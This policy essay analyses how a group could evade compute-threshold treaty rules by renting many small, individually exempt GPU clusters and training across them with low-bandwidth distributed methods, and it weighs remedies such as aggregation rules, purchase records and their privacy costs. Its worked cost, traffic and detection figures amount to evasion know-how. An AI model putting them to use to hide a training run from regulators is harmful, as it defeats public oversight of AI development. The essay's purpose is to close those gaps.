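Suppose a group wants to train a model on 800 H100s without attracting attention. It could set up 50 clusters of 16 chips in different places, each small enough to be exempt under the proposed treaty. Together the clusters would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12.7 million, and even 48 of them would exceed the 12 million at which the US rule on data centres requires a licence.

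At 40% of their peak speed, the 800 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in 37 days, compared with five years for one cluster. If splitting the work between separate sites wasted a third of their computation, they would need 55 days. The chips would cost about $25 million at MIRI's price, so the operator would be a company or a government, even if the leases were in other names.

The treaty's definition already makes pooling illegal, because it counts chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, wherever they are. The US rule likewise adds up data centres that work as a unified whole, but it applies to suppliers and operators who know the data centres are being used that way. Even a perfect legal definition can fail when nobody can see all the pooled chips. If a Chinese company rents 16 chips from each of 50 unrelated data centres, each operator sees a small customer and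 has no reason to suspect the other 49 rentals.

This mattered little for a long time, because chips in separate places could not train a large model efficiently. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustments take up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which takes eight minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. If each step covers 4 million tokens, a cluster of 16 H100s needs about 2.3 seconds to compute its share, so the chips would spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

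Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a way around this, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and the sites then combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, each site calculates for about 19 minutes and sends data for eight minutes, and it can do much of the sending while it calculates. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can reduce the model's quality somewhat.

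Two public projects show how far this has come:

- In late 2024, the American company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. It used up to 112 H100s on three continents, and the chips were busy 83% of the time.
- In March 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B described training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants anywhere could join or leave over the internet. The developers found the result competitive with models that others had trained in one place with a similar amount of computing.

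By the usual rule of thumb, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 and almost half the treaty's upper limit. Training across separate sites therefore works in 2026 for models of moderate size, but it is much less promising as a way to train the most powerful models in secret. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the 800 chips ten years. To finish in 100 days, the group would need to buy and hide about 1,800 clusters of 16 chips, which would cost over $900 million.

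Memory is another obstacle. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a cluster with 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of up to about 80 billion parameters. The treaty's drafters included the memory limit for this reason. The limit makes training a larger model harder but doesn't prevent it. A group could split the model between sites, though the sites would then have to exchange data far more often, or it could save memory by using less precise numbers.

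Internet traffic is becoming a weaker clue. In the example with 30 billion parameters, each site would send about 4.5 terabytes a day, which would stand out on a household connection. The method behind Covenant-72B compresses the changes more than a hundredfold, which would reduce the traffic to about 45 gigabytes a day, no more than a family uses if it watches a lot of high-definition video. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second, but this kind of training needs only a small fraction of that speed.

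### Closing the gaps, and the price in privacy

Lawmakers can keep an exemption for private use and limit how much it weakens enforcement in several ways. Each requires someone to learn more about private individuals, though not always the same ones.

| Remedy | Works best against | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Add up linked amounts | Pooled computing | Providers compare customers, perhaps with their rivals |
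| Keep records of purchases | Smuggling in small lots | Sellers hold lists of who owns what |
| Bind the supplier, not the user | Misuse of hosted models and apps | Low for built-in safeguards, high if the supplier reads requests |
| Allow no exemption for the gravest uses | Child abuse images and weapons | Police may search a suspect's home and devices |

Banking law shows how an aggregation rule can work. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a separate crime. A similar offence for computing would punish customers who deliberately divide a training run among providers, even if no provider broke a rule. To detect these customers, providers would have to compare records. They could limit this to customers who rent at least eight chips for a month, which costs about $15,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Few private individuals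 spend that much, so hobbyists would lose little privacy. Companies would lose more, unless a public authority or an independent auditor compared the records.

Experience with cold medicine suggests that records alone do not stop determined buyers. American methamphetamine makers got around limits on sales of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant used to make the drug, by sending many people to buy the permitted amount each, a practice called smurfing. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office reported that electronic logs had helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories. Records of chip sales may work somewhat better, because 800 data-centre chips are harder to collect than a few hundred boxes of tablets and each chip has a serial number.

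A register of gaming cards would be much harder to justify. It would list huge numbers of people who play games, and burglars could use a leaked copy to find expensive hardware. Sellers could record only orders of more than, for example, four high-end cards, which would exclude almost all private buyers. Someone who wanted 37 cards could still place ten orders under different names, but that would take more effort and leave more evidence than a single order.

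The EU's approach to deepfakes protects private users fairly well, because a developer can train a model to refuse without knowing who is asking. Privacy is harder to protect when the supplier must also monitor for misuse. The European Commission says such monitoring should not become general surveillance of what users do. A provider might comply by checking requests automatically and letting staff see only those its software flags.

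Supplier duties can lead to surveillance in the home. In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones compare photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. A law that held suppliers responsible for everything people do with a model on their own computers would create pressure to install similar software on every machine. This monitoring would also fail for published weights, because users can remove the software.

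For child abuse images and weapons, it makes sense to have no private-use exemption and to bind the user as well as the supplier. South Korea went further in 2024 and made it a crime even to possess or watch a sexual deepfake, with up to three years in prison. Such a law doesn't require anyone to monitor the public, but it does lead the police to search suspects' devices. A judge can require evidence before a search, but the searches are deeply invasive, and a broad offence gives the police more reasons to ask for one. The offence needs to require that the person knowingly kept or sought out the deepfake, so that someone who was sent one in a group chat without asking for it doesn't have to hand over a phone to prove it.

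The best choice depends on how much computing the misuse needs. For large training runs, counting linked purchases and rentals together would barely affect private individuals, because hardly any of them own or rent 16 data-centre chips. For a sexual deepfake that takes a few seconds to make on one graphics card, no limit on quantity would help, and monitoring everyone's computer would invade privacy more than most people would accept. Building safeguards into common tools and making it a crime to create such fakes would still miss a skilled person who works alone and tells nobody.
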